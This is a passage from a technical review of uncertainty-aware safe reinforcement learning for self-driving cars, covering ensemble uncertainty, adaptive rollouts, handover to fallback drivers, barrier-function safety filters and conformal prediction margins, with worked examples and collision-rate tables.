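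The SAGE and GTR2L papers both say that the signal covers epistemic uncertainty, and both use ensembles, but their formulas leave out how much the ensemble members disagree. SAGE's formula for $\hat\sigma$ averages the spread that each member predicts. GTR2L's paper first defines an uncertainty that includes disagreement, then omits it from the formula that combines the ensemble's predictions. If half the members predict that the van will be 10 metres away and the other half predict 20 metres, each with a spread of half a metre, the average spread is only half a metre, even though each prediction is 5 metres from the ensemble's mean. CAP has the same weakness in its version for measured states, which uses the largest predicted spread, but not in its version for images.

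Predicted spread may still rise in unfamiliar traffic. SAGE's fear signal increased when its car switched to a new route, though part of the increase could have come from predicted cost.

GTR2L's limit is also very loose. With $\beta$ at 0.9 and the average danger signal capped at 0.5, a policy with no uncertainty could have a predicted violation probability of up to 0.56, and maximum uncertainty lowers this only to 0.44. A separate, very large penalty for violations in the critics' training probably does more to prevent collisions. On a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout and a motorway entrance, GTR2L collided in 5 percent of test drives, compared with 17 percent for a Lagrangian method without a world model.

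### Shorter rollouts

Besides raising the cost, uncertainty can change how far ahead the software trusts its predictions. GTR2L shortens its rollouts as uncertainty rises:

$$m^* = \big\lfloor \mathrm{clip}\big(m_{\text{base}} - k\,\hat\sigma,\; m_{\min},\; m_{\max}\big) \big\rfloor$$

If the normal length is 10 steps and $k$ is 8, an uncertainty of 0.5 reduces the length to 6 steps. Clipping keeps the length between a minimum and a maximum.

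At the end of training, the full GTR2L system collided in 6 percent of drives. Removing its reasoning about other drivers added 5 percentage points, and removing the adaptive rollout length as well added another 2.5. The comparison has no figure for removing the adaptive length alone.

*ELVIS* (2026), a planning method for camera-based control, uses a more gradual version. It lowers the mixing weight in the λ-return when uncertainty rises, so the estimate relies more on the critic and less on distant predicted steps. At a weight of 0.5, rather than SafeDreamer's 0.95, half the estimate depends on the critic's output after a single step.

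Shorter rollouts also miss distant dangers, so a car should slow down as its reliable prediction horizon shrinks. If its predictions are reliable for only 1.5 seconds and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within that time only from 27 km/h or less.

### Handing over control

A car can also hand control to a person, a set of rules or another policy. SAGE does this when its fear signal exceeds a threshold, and keeps the replacement in control for a short time to prevent rapid switching. It lowers the threshold when the world model's recent predictions have been poor, so it hands over control earlier in unfamiliar traffic. SAGE then trains its own policy to imitate the replacement's actions, giving the most weight to those that its critic rates above the policy's own.

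SAGE was tested on scenes from Waymo recordings. In the harder versions, software made the other vehicles behave more dangerously, for example by cutting in suddenly. The table gives the collision rates on 100 scenes that SAGE had not trained on. FNI-RL is an earlier method with a similar danger signal, and SAC is the model-free method described above.

| Method | Original traffic | More dangerous traffic |
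|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

These results are weak evidence on whether handovers would work as a safeguard on the road, because the aim was to train a policy to drive without help. They also don't separate the effect of the uncertainty signal from the benefit of having an expert to imitate. In SAGE's test on a new route, the expert had already trained on that route, and a car in unfamiliar traffic would not have that advantage.

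SAGE also steered a small wheeled robot through four indoor courses and succeeded in all 20 trials on each. Even with no failures in 80 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4 percent. According to the paper, the fear signal may be wrong when sensors fail or conditions are very unusual, which is when a handover would matter most.

If a planner hands over control when it is uncertain, the fallback must be able to drive. Latyshev and colleagues use a trained policy as SPOWL's fallback, but it may repeat the planner's mistakes because both rely on the same critics. A fixed braking rule is more independent of the planner.

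### Filters that override an unsafe action

A safety filter leaves the planner in control but changes any action that breaks a safety rule. RUDC, a system that Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, tested at simulated junctions, uses a control barrier function. For each nearby vehicle, the function $h$ is the squared distance to it minus the square of a required distance, so $h$ is positive while the car is far enough away. In its simplest form, the rule is

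$$h_{k+1} \ge (1-\alpha)\,h_k$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a margin of 50 square metres can shrink to no less than 45 at the next step and no less than 40.5 at the one after, so it can approach zero but never cross it. The filter finds the acceleration and steering that satisfy this rule for every vehicle and road edge while staying as close as possible to the policy's choice.

Following this rule guarantees that the car keeps the required distance if the margin is positive at the start, the motion model is correct, and an action that satisfies the rule is always available. RUDC assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity, and trains a small network to correct the resulting errors. The brakes or steering may be too weak for any action to satisfy the rule, and Li and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

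RUDC has no world model. It uses five critics that each predict a range of returns, and it measures uncertainty by combining their disagreement about the worst quarter of outcomes with the randomness each one predicts. The filter tightens the rule when uncertainty is above its 95th percentile and loosens it otherwise. The loosened rule can let the margin fall below zero, so the guarantee no longer covers ordinary driving.

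A camera-based car could apply a safety filter to the latent state of a world model rather than to measured positions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) explains that robust filters usually account for randomness by assuming worst-case disturbances, but that epistemic uncertainty in the learned model can still make a latent filter unreliable. A filter can treat unfamiliar states as unsafe and steer the car away from them. The car then avoids everything the model correctly marks as dangerous, provided that the model is accurate in every state the filter counts as familiar and that some action always keeps the car within those states, though nobody can verify either condition for open traffic.

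### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from measured errors, so it works with an inaccurate model too. Engineers first collect manoeuvres that were not used to train the model and measure how far each prediction was from the outcome. They sort the $n$ errors and take the one at position

$$k = \big\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \big\rceil$$

as the margin. The next error exceeds this margin with probability at most $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is now the accepted failure rate. With 999 predictions of the van's position and $\alpha$ at 0.005, the margin is the 995th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the planner keeps an extra 1.2 metres from the predicted position. A poor model makes the margin larger but does not invalidate it.

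The same procedure can set $\kappa$. Engineers divide each error by the model's uncertainty estimate and use the 995th smallest ratio as $\kappa$. The margin then widens as the estimated uncertainty increases. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines conformal methods with robust model predictive control in a latent world model.

The guarantee assumes that the new manoeuvre is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information, as if all of them were drawn at random from the same source. Driving in a new city can break this assumption. The planner can also break it, because model exploitation may make errors larger on the manoeuvres it picks than on the recorded ones. To allow for this, engineers would have to measure errors on manoeuvres that the planner chose.

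The probability is also an average over situations. A margin that fails in 0.5 percent of all manoeuvres could fail every time a motorcycle appears, if motorcycles are rare enough. The probability applies to one prediction at a time, so covering a 15-step plan requires a margin based on the largest error in each plan. Strict guarantees need a lot of data. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 requires at least 199 recorded errors, and an $\alpha$ of one in 80,000 requires at least 79,999.

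### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

All these methods assume that uncertainty is a useful sign of danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, however, penalizing uncertainty about the dynamics raised a planner's collision rate from 26 to 34 percent. The paper reports 200 trials for its comparison of world models. If each of these collision rates also came from 200 trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time. The result is a reason to doubt the assumption, but far from proof that such penalties generally do harm.

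One possible explanation is that the penalty draws the car towards familiar but dangerous states. For example, a model may accurately predict what happens when a car follows a lorry too closely, but have little training data about the empty lane beside it. The paper proposes using signals from outside the model, such as the smallest distance that a laser scanner measures and the time to collision. These signals don't depend on the world model being right, but they can't reveal a motorcycle that the scanner doesn't detect.

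Uncertainty is harder to estimate when the model predicts latent states. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that ensembles have worked well for models of measured positions and speeds, and examines their limitations in recurrent state-space models like Dreamer's. Such an ensemble could fail, for example, if the encoder gives an unfamiliar scene the same code as a familiar one, because every member would then receive a familiar input and they would all agree.

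### When caution stops the car

The main practical objection is that a cautious car may be useless or may stop somewhere dangerous. RUDC's results for left turns in dense traffic, averaged over three training runs, show how useless a cautious car can be. In these results, a violation is a collision or a broken traffic rule.

| Version | Completed the turn | Violation | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
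| No filter | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed filter | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| Filter that adapts to uncertainty | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

The fixed filter had the fewest violations mainly because the car hardly moved. Among drives that did not run out of time, 29 percent ended in a violation with the fixed filter and 8 percent with the adaptive one. Recovery RL, which hands control to a backup policy when risk exceeds a fixed threshold, ran out of time in 47 percent of the same turns and still had violations in 16 percent.

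Supporters of adaptive caution can argue that these failures come from applying the same strictness everywhere. RUDC's filter intervenes less when its critics' estimates are less uncertain, and CAP lowers $\kappa$ after safe episodes. The argument is convincing that adaptive caution makes the car more useful, but the adaptive filter still had more than twice as many violations per attempt as the fixed one. An operator who cares only about harm per attempt would prefer the car that hardly moves, at least in a simulator where blocking a junction isn't penalized.

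A stationary car can cause a crash, so stopping needs a predicted cost like any other action. Suppose the limit on pessimistic cost is 0.005, and the car is waiting at the line to turn across a van's lane. Waiting has a pessimistic cost of 0.001 and turning has one of 0.019, so waiting is clearly better. A second later, the car is across the van's lane, where stopping has a pessimistic cost of 0.3 and completing the turn still has one of 0.019. Both exceed the limit, but the car should complete the turn, and a fallback that always brakes would choose the worse option. A good planner would have resolved the uncertainty before the car left the line.

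When GTR2L's world model predicts that an action is high-risk, the software adds random noise to the action, which can make it safer or more dangerous. Comparing the pessimistic costs of all available actions, including stopping, is a better response, but it requires a model that can predict what happens to a stationary car. Careful drivers rarely stop in the middle of a junction, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of this.
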